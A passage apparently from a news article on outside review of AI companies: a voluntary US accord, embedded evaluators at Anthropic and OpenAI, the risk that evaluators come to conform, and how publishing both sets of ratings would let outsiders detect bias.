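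In the United States as a whole, outside review remains voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much greater access. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. McCandlish says METR's November investigation was separate from this commitment but illustrates why evaluators are a good idea. Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than Anthropic has announced for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

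Embedded evaluators could catch much more than people who read a finished report, because they could see failed tests, rejected drafts and disagreements among staff. But they would also spend months with the people they assess, which could make them more likely to conform. Evaluators could reduce this problem by recording their own rating before they learn the company's, as experts in the IDEA protocol make private estimates before a discussion.

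Publishing both the company's and the outside evaluator's ratings would also give outsiders the record they need to detect bias. Suppose the two disagree about ten models, and the company gives the lower rating nine times. If each were equally likely to give the lower rating, the chance of the company doing so at least nine times would be about 1 per cent. The comparison would show that their disagreements weren't random, but not which of them was right.
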